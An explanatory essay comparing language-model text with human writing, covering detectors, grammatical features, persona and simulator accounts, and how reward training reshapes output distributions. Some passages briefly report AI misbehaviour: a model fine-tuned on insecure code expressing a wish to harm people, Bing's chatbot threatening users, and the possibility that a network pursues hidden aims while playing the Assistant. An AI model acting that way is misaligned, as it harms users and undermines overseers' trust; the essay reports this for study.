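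A model can have the same average loss on the source's text as on its own samples and still be wrong. Suppose the source is a coin that always lands heads, and the model gives heads and tails equal probability. The model's loss is 10 bits on every sequence of ten tosses, whether the sequence comes from the source or from the model. But the model produces ten heads in only one of 1,024 draws on average, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1,023/1,024.

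The loss on human text is H(P) + KL(P‖Q), and the loss on the model's own samples is H(Q). The two are equal whenever H(Q) − H(P) equals KL(P‖Q), which can happen even when Q differs from P. Comparing them therefore catches models that are overconfident or underconfident on average, but it can't show whether they spread their probability over the right texts. For this reason, Kang and colleagues also compare clusters, variety and the order of moves in a dialogue.

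### What human judges can't see

Human judges are good at recognising nonsense but have no way of knowing what a model never writes. Suppose people write 1,000 different sentences equally often and a model always writes the same one of them. A human judge who sees a single sentence finds it normal and can only guess whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows the model's distribution Q as well as the human distribution P, would almost always be right, because the total variation distance between the two is 0.999.

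Hashimoto and colleagues designed HUSE, the measure that Holtzman and colleagues applied to GPT-2, to catch this. They asked 20 people to rate how typical each text was and used the average rating as a substitute for P. (For Reddit comments, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the real frequency.) The model's own log-probability per word supplied Q. A simple classifier then labelled each text according to the 16 texts with the most similar pair of values. HUSE is twice its error rate, so we can convert the published scores into accuracies:

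| Task and temperature | Classifier with ratings only | Classifier with ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 71% | 74% |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Reddit replies, 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Reddit replies, 0.7 | 54% | 76% |

Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines look so typical that ratings were nearly useless for identifying them. But it also removed much of the variety found in human headlines, and the second classifier became more accurate. Each comparison used only 100 human and 100 model texts, so the rise in accuracy for Reddit replies is uncertain, though the rise for headlines is too large to be chance.

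A judge can also be consistently wrong. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. If the conversations had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been about 50%. Reversing every verdict would have made the judges right 70% of the time, so they had noticed a difference but mislabeled it. A model can win such a test by always giving the reply that judges consider most human, even though people's own replies vary and are sometimes odd. The result therefore shows that the model can pass for a person, but it is evidence against the model being close to P.

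### How decoding changes detection

Most papers on detectors report results for one decoding rule. Dubois and colleagues tested 37 decoding settings on a base model, Llama-3.2-3B. They took 2,000 human texts from eleven fields and had the model write a counterpart to each under every setting, so any change in the results came from decoding. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random model text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. Fast-DetectGPT, the second detector in the table, also compares a text's surprise with the level expected under a model.

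| Temperature | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.167 |

At a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars separated almost all pairs but gave the human text the more machine-like score. A value near 0, as in this case, is as informative as a value near 1. Both detectors rely on model text being less surprising than human text, but at high temperatures it is more surprising. At some temperature in between, the average surprise of the two must match, even if the texts differ in other ways. The detectors' success also fell sharply as the model became more uncertain about the next token, with correlations of about −0.9, but it hardly depended on how far a setting moved the model from its original probabilities. A detector's score is therefore a poor measure of distance from human text.

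A trained classifier can use many features at once. Dubois and colleagues trained one on human texts and unaltered samples, and it correctly classified 96% of new texts of the same kinds. That implies a distance of at least 0.92 between these human texts and the model's plain output. The samples were drawn without a decoding rule, so the difference can't be due to one. A classifier trained on all 37 settings reached at least 95% accuracy on each.

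The classifier's accuracy fell to 72% on average when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source. It had evidently learned features specific to the human texts it was trained on, and perhaps also signs such as texts stopping mid-sentence at the length limit. Part of the difference between the human and model texts may therefore have little to do with how the language model uses language.

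### Grammar in five kinds of text

The features that distinguish model text from human text also depend on the kind of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open assistants, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with human writers in five registers, the varieties of language people use in different situations. For each register, the researchers took 600 human texts of about 400 words and asked every assistant to write texts for the same situations. The prompts described the situation, for example with a news summary or the speakers' ages and topics, but contained none of the original text. The assistants sampled at temperature 1 without truncation.

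A program counted 67 grammatical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from other words. The linguist Douglas Biber had introduced this list in 1988. To compare collections, the researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It assigns each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1 based on their features, and then

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average among model texts − 2 × average between the two

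If both collections come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.58, the result is 0.10. Two random samples of human texts rarely differed by more than 0.0025, and every assistant exceeded that amount in every register.

Model size didn't determine which assistant came closest. The Qwen models did best on conversations, stories and news, although they were among the smaller ones, while Apertus 70B did best on research papers and how-to articles. Showing the assistants up to three human examples usually helped only a little. A simple classifier that used only the 67 counts could also identify the assistants' texts:

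| Register | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 98.8% | 0.999 |
| Introductions to research papers | 95.1% | 0.989 |
| How-to articles | 92.0% | 0.981 |
| Short stories | 92.3% | 0.970 |
| News | 95.4% | 0.992 |
| All five together | 88.1% | 0.949 |

The last row has the lowest value, presumably because a feature that suggests a model wrote a conversation can be normal in a research paper. In every register, the assistants used longer words than people did. With few exceptions, they also used more adjectives before nouns, more nouns such as "improvement", and fewer past-tense verbs. Their texts varied less than human ones in every register except conversation.

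The result for conversation probably overstates the gap. The human texts were transcripts of real speech, while the assistants wrote a conversation from a description. People given the same task would also leave out most of the hesitations and false starts. The assistants were still easy to identify in news and stories, where the comparison is fairer.

### How close base models are

Nieth and colleagues left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions. They cite earlier experiments in which a Llama base model, asked to continue human texts, produced text much closer to human writing on such features than its assistant version did. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors often classified text from base models as human, but not text from the assistants made from them. In Kang and colleagues' dialogue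 experiments, text from base models also came close to human text on the loss check and on MAUVE, while text from assistants did not.

These results are consistent evidence that post-training causes many of the differences that detectors look for, but weaker evidence that base models match P. A detector built to find the habits of assistants will classify any text without those habits as human. The loss check doesn't show where the probability lies, MAUVE doesn't measure differences within clusters, and the dialogue experiments scored single turns, which are too short for small differences to add up to much.

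Two findings, however, suggest that base models' text still differs from human text. A classifier distinguished a base model's unaltered output from comparable human text with 96% accuracy, though some of the clues it used were superficial. Cao and colleagues found that base models larger than that one still become more uncertain as they write, while their loss on human text stays level. Neither finding covers the base models behind the leading assistants of 2026.

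Text from base models is probably close to human text on the features that researchers have measured, especially in short passages, but an ideal judge could probably still identify nearly all of the longer texts. This would not make them implausible, because two human writers whose word frequencies differed as slightly as in the example of the ten common words would be just as easy to tell apart over 1,000 words.

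## From many authors to one assistant

A base model learns from the writing of millions of people and has to continue a text as one of them might. The guessing experiments led to a formula in which a good predictor averages over possible writers. Several researchers have based an account of language models on this average. It also helps explain what changes when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

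### Working out who is writing

Kang and colleagues apply the formula to conversations. If c is the conversation so far and u is what a person says next, then

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | z, c)

where the sum runs over all the hidden states z that the speaker could be in. A state covers the speaker's character as well as their mood, beliefs and goals at that moment.

Suppose 30% of writers are British and spell the word "colour" 95% of the time, while the rest spell it that way 2% of the time. The first time the word comes up, the probability of the British spelling is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.299. By Bayes' rule, a writer who has used this spelling once is British with probability 0.285/0.299, or about 95%.

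| Spellings so far | Writer is British | Next spelling is "colour" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 30% | 30% |
| colour | 95% | 91% |
| colour, colour | 99.9% | 95% |
| colour, color | 51% | 49% |
| color | 2% | 4% |

The hidden state also connects unrelated words. If British writers choose "lorry" over "truck" 90% of the time and other writers 1%, a single "colour" raises the probability of "lorry" from 28% to 86%.

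A perfect language model assigns these probabilities whether or not it contains anything like a list of writers, because the formula holds for any text that people in different states produce. Whether trained networks represent the writer is an empirical question.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022) tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. One group believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and consists of ten statements that author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without giving it any information about the authors.

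The network then wrote articles, of which 31% fitted an author of the first group, 33% one of the second, and 36% only one of the third. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state after the fifth statement identified the author's group in 98% of new articles, which is about as good as possible. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an author of the third group has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five statements from the same set. Even an ideal reader would then get the group wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%.

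Andreas also started the network in the average internal state for articles from the first group, and 89% of its output then matched that group. The internal state therefore affects what the network writes.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an older network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal values showed with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and setting this value made the network write praise or complaints. The belief-state experiments found comparable summaries of hidden states in transformers.

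But models don't always keep to one consistent author. A version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that the mother had always made it for them in childhood. (Andreas always took the most probable token, so random draws might have gone differently.)

### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the same idea to chatbots. The simplest chatbot is a base model given a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model continues this text as the described character probably would. A short description fits many characters, and each new line of the conversation rules some out. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that such conversations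 had come to resemble familiar plots about rejected lovers and rebellious machines.

They compare this to the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot in that role gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without having picked an object. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits those answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

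Suppose that in games with the same questions and answers, people had a wardrobe in mind 50% of the time, a piano 30% and a door 20%. If a perfect sampler of such games regenerated its reply many times, it would name the objects in these proportions, while a person who chose the piano would say "piano" every time. The finished transcripts would not differ, because over many games people and the sampler would name the objects in the same proportions. Regeneration reveals the difference because a network without hidden notes computes its reply from the visible text alone, so nothing fixes the object in advance if the text doesn't.

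Shanahan and colleagues describe the outcome they expect but give no counts. They also note that a chatbot could write its object down in a hidden monologue, as current assistants with hidden reasoning can. The test can show that an assistant did not choose its object in advance, but not that it did. An assistant may name the same object every time without having chosen it beforehand, just as GPT-4o usually answered 42 when Jang and colleagues asked for a random number.

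### What stands behind the characters

Shanahan and colleagues took the idea of a model as a simulator from the pseudonymous writer Janus, who proposed it in 2022. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics because it governs how a text develops. The characters, or simulacra, arise within the text. The same model can continue a dialogue between two people with opposite goals, so neither person's goals belong to the model.

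These accounts agree that a base model as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but they disagree about whether it has beliefs and goals while it plays a character. Andreas accepts that it does, in the same sense that a robot's planning program has them. Shanahan and colleagues ascribe them only to the character. In their view, the simulator has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and a user who provokes a chatbot into threats has not uncovered its true voice. They concede that the distinction starts to look moot once a chatbot can send emails.

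Yudkowsky's argument raises another difficulty, because if predicting people takes abilities that none of them have, the simulator must be more capable than any of its characters. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, but ability doesn't imply a goal. Janus argues that text prediction gives a network no reason to develop one, since its output during training never affects the text it sees next. This seems right for base models, but it doesn't cover post-training, in which developers score what the model writes and adjust the model accordingly.

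### The assistant as a selected character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extend the account to post-trained models. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Users mostly interact with this character.

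The account helps explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain that each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

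To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network initially treats the Assistant as a competent helper with probability 98% and as a saboteur with probability 2%. A helper leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and a saboteur in 60%. One insecure program then raises the probability of a saboteur to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.0098) = 55%, and a second raises it to 99%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters write it equally often, and the probability stays at 2%. Consistent with this, models trained on the same code with such a request did not become broadly harmful in experiments. Neural networks don't update exactly by Bayes' rule, so the calculation only shows the direction of the effect.

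Assistants also describe themselves in ways that fit a human character better than a program. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this.

Other findings fit less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that pick up arbitrary quirks from stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and calls it unlikely that any coherent persona from pretraining has these habits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the assistant as a composite of fragments from many speakers, which would make it a new character unlike anyone in the corpus.

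Post-training can change a model's predictions about the user and the world around the Assistant, as well as the Assistant's own lines. This is a further difficulty for the view that the Assistant is only one character, because its preferences should then not affect the model's predictions about anyone else. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) discusses a test in which a coin toss decides whether the Assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, but the post-trained model gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task. In Olmo 3, this bias appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but it never appeared in a parallel version trained for long reasoning.

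Studies of the networks' internals suggest that the Assistant is built from the same features as other characters but has a special place among them. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models largely reuse the internal features they formed in pretraining, including those for traits such as sarcasm and secrecy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the space of personas by asking a model to play many characters and recording its internal state as it answers. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), these states vary most along a direction that tracks how close a character is to the Assistant.

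Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the Assistant character explains the model's behavior. On one view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the character. On another, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them.

### What a reward does to the probabilities

We can describe the effect of post-training without deciding what the characters are. A common method gives each answer x a reward r(x) and trains a new distribution π to earn a high average reward. A penalty keeps π close to the base model Q, so the quantity to maximise is

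average of r(x) under π − b × KL(π‖Q)

where b sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is in nats. The best possible π is

π*(x) = Q(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, we can substitute r(x) = b ln [π*(x)/Q(x)] + b ln Z into the quantity above, which turns it into

b ln Z − b × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π = π*.

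Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward for one is higher by 0.2. If b = 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes e^(0.2/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other, which changes the split from 50:50 to about 88:12.

| Penalty b | Better answer's advantage | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 55:45 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 88:12 |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 98:2 |
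| 0.01 | 485 million times | almost 100:0 |

The model is now trained toward π* instead of P. If people really write the two answers equally often, a model that splits them 88:12 has an extra loss of 0.63 bits, on average, each time the choice comes up. Training still produces this split because it gets a higher reward.

In one special case, the target is still a selection of human text. Suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader approves of x, and b = 1. The factor exp(r(x)/b) is then that probability, and by Bayes' rule π* is the distribution of the base model's texts that one random reader has approved. With b = 0.1, the factor is the tenth power of the probability, as if ten random readers all had to approve. If 90% of readers approve of one text and 70% approve of another, and the base model produces both equally often, the split is 56:44 with one reader and 93:7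 with ten.

Rewards can also damage calibration. If a group of questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%, a calibrated base model gives A a probability of 0.7. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.4 more than B on average. With b = 0.1, the odds for A rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, so the model answers A 99% of the time, though A is still right only 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found similar overconfidence in many models after post-training, but their comparison doesn't show that this mechanism caused it.

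Real post-training is messier than the formula. Developers also train on chosen answers, stop before reaching π*, and use rewards that only approximate what they want.

### Base models and assistants as conversation partners

Kang and colleagues measured how far post-training moves models away from what people say. They tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each a base model and the assistant made from it. For every context, each model wrote eight versions of the next human turn. The contexts came from five collections of conversations: Reddit discussions between people, people's chats with AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS), conversations about bookings and tourist information (MultiWOZ), and travel planning (DialOp). Base models received only the transcript, while assistants were also instructed to continue as the user.

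The table gives MAUVE scores for four of the pairs, with the base model's score first and the assistant's second. The best possible score is 1.

| Collection | Mistral 24B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.69 |
| WildChat | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.78 |
| LMSYS | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
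| MultiWOZ | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.35 |
| DialOp | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

On the first three collections, most base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, though Llama's fell outside this range on the two collections of AI chats. Every assistant scored lower than its base model on these three collections. All base models scored much lower on MultiWOZ and DialOp, where speakers have a set task, and the Qwen2.5 assistants scored slightly higher than their base models on MultiWOZ. MultiWOZ and DialOp supplied fewer contexts (807 and 306, compared with 1,024 for each of the others), which may lower the scores. Comparing one half of the human turns with the other half would show by how much.

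In one travel-planning conversation, the user had a list of private wishes, including outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how the user was. In the user's role, the person and the base model both replied that they were fine and said thanks. The assistant said it was in town for the day and wanted outdoor seating and places that were careful about COVID. Across the models, assistants expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

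Assistants also varied less than base models. Qwen3's base model and assistant each continued a Reddit thread eight times. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.3 distinct continuations and the assistant 3.3. Each thread has only one human reply at that point, so nobody knows how many distinct replies eight people would have written.

Base models do less well on the loss check than on the MAUVE scores. Kang and colleagues describe base models' loss as close to equal on human turns and their own. On Reddit, however, Mistral's base model had a perplexity of 10.7 on human turns and 17.2 on its own, a difference in loss of 0.7 bits per token. Its samples were too surprising, as GPT-2's were under unaltered sampling. The Qwen3 assistant had a much larger gap in the other direction, with a perplexity of 86 on human turns and 3.3 on its own.

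In terms of the mixture formula, Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation. A base model given a few careless messages continues carelessly, while an assistant tends to keep its own voice. But base models don't take on a speaker completely. A perfect average over speakers would include each speaker's ignorance, but Kang and colleagues say that base models struggle to "unknow" what a less educated speaker wouldn't know, and that they make typical human mistakes less often than people do.

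The researchers also acknowledge that all five collections are in English, that no single measure is definitive, and that base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of a speaker's intentions in long conversations. The assistants' different prompts may explain part of the gap. Still, the differences on the first three collections are large and consistent enough to suggest that post-training causes much of the loss.

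### Time as a river

Assistants from different developers also tend to resemble each other. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They took this as a sign of a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the metaphors for time in the 750 answers. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving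 in only 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two clusters. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers.

They also criticise how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. It counted two answers as nearly the same if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, whose similarity is typically about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

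Neither study asked people for metaphors. Time as a river is a very old comparison, and if 80% of people chose it, a perfect sampler would choose it 80% of the time too. But suppose people and a base model both choose it only 40% of the time, and raters slightly prefer those answers. In the reward formula with b = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.18 would raise the model's share to about 80%. If developers use similar raters, their assistants will drift towards the same answer even if they share no training data. Testing this explanation would require answers from people and from base models.

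### Getting variety back

Raising the temperature can restore variety, but it flattens the base model's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward. Going from 1 to 2 turns the split of 88:12 back into 73:27, but it also makes a nonsense word that was 10,000 times less probable than a sensible one only 100 times less probable. *Artificial Hivemind* found that min-p sampling, which limits such noise, did little for variety, and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

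Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this conclusion, because the failure of one decoding rule is little evidence that other remedies would fail. In their own experiments, changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. Asking for a list of metaphors may be one way to do this. Five of the 15 models often replied with several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the data appeared only in such lists. These models could produce the rare comparisons but hardly ever put them first.

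Kang and colleagues combine two models in what they call a tandem, in which a base model proposes several replies and an assistant picks one without changing it. This limits how far the output can move from the base model. With eight independent proposals, a given reply can be picked only if it is among them, so its probability can rise at most eightfold, whereas the factor exp(r/b) has no such limit. On Reddit, a tandem with Mistral's base model scored 0.93 on MAUVE, slightly below the base model alone, and kept most of that model's variety. On MultiWOZ it scored 0.87, well above the base model's 0.67. But a tandem with Qwen3's base model scored only 0.40 there, compared with 0.71 for the base model alone, so the method isn't reliable yet.

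Other methods avoid the assistant. Kang and colleagues mention earlier work that gives a base model a long life story to continue, which ties it to one person more firmly than a list of traits does. Some researchers train base models further on human conversations.

### Base models that have read assistants

All of these comparisons treat the base model as the human reference, which is becoming less accurate. Recent base models such as Olmo 3's have trained on instructions and on text that other models wrote, so the assistant is one of the authors in the mixture formula. If a text starts with a question to an AI system, the most probable author of the reply is an AI system, so a base model that continues in an assistant's voice is predicting its corpus correctly.

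Developers may encourage this. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training data, so that post-training has better material to select from. This could narrow the gap between a base model and its assistant while moving both away from human writing. Qwen3's base models score high on human turns, which suggests that they haven't moved far from human writing when the context clearly calls for a person, but those models are small and no longer recent.

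### Whether an assistant still samples human text

An assistant can arguably still be described as a sampler of plausible human text. The factor exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model, is never zero, so the ideal result of reward training can produce the same texts as the base model and differs only in how often it produces each one. Assistants also largely reuse features that formed while the network learned to predict people, and they sometimes refer to their ancestors. If the reward measures what readers approve of and the penalty is strong, the output is close to a selection of the better texts that people might write.

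The case against viewing the assistant as a sampler of human text is that a sampler has to get the frequencies right, and post-training deliberately changes them. When the penalty for departing from the base model is weak, a few answers crowd out the rest, and nothing in the reward favours answers that people commonly give. The assistant's habits also leave recognisable traces. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* cites findings that some post-trained models can recognise their own text out of context, while base models can't. A model whose output matched human writing exactly would have nothing to recognise. The base models' failure is weaker evidence, since they may lack the skill.

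The case against is stronger when an assistant is used in place of many people, as in a simulated survey, because such uses depend on how often each answer appears. A thousand of an assistant's replies to the same question don't have the same mix of answers as replies from a thousand people. This matters much less for a single reply, which is usually something a person could have written.
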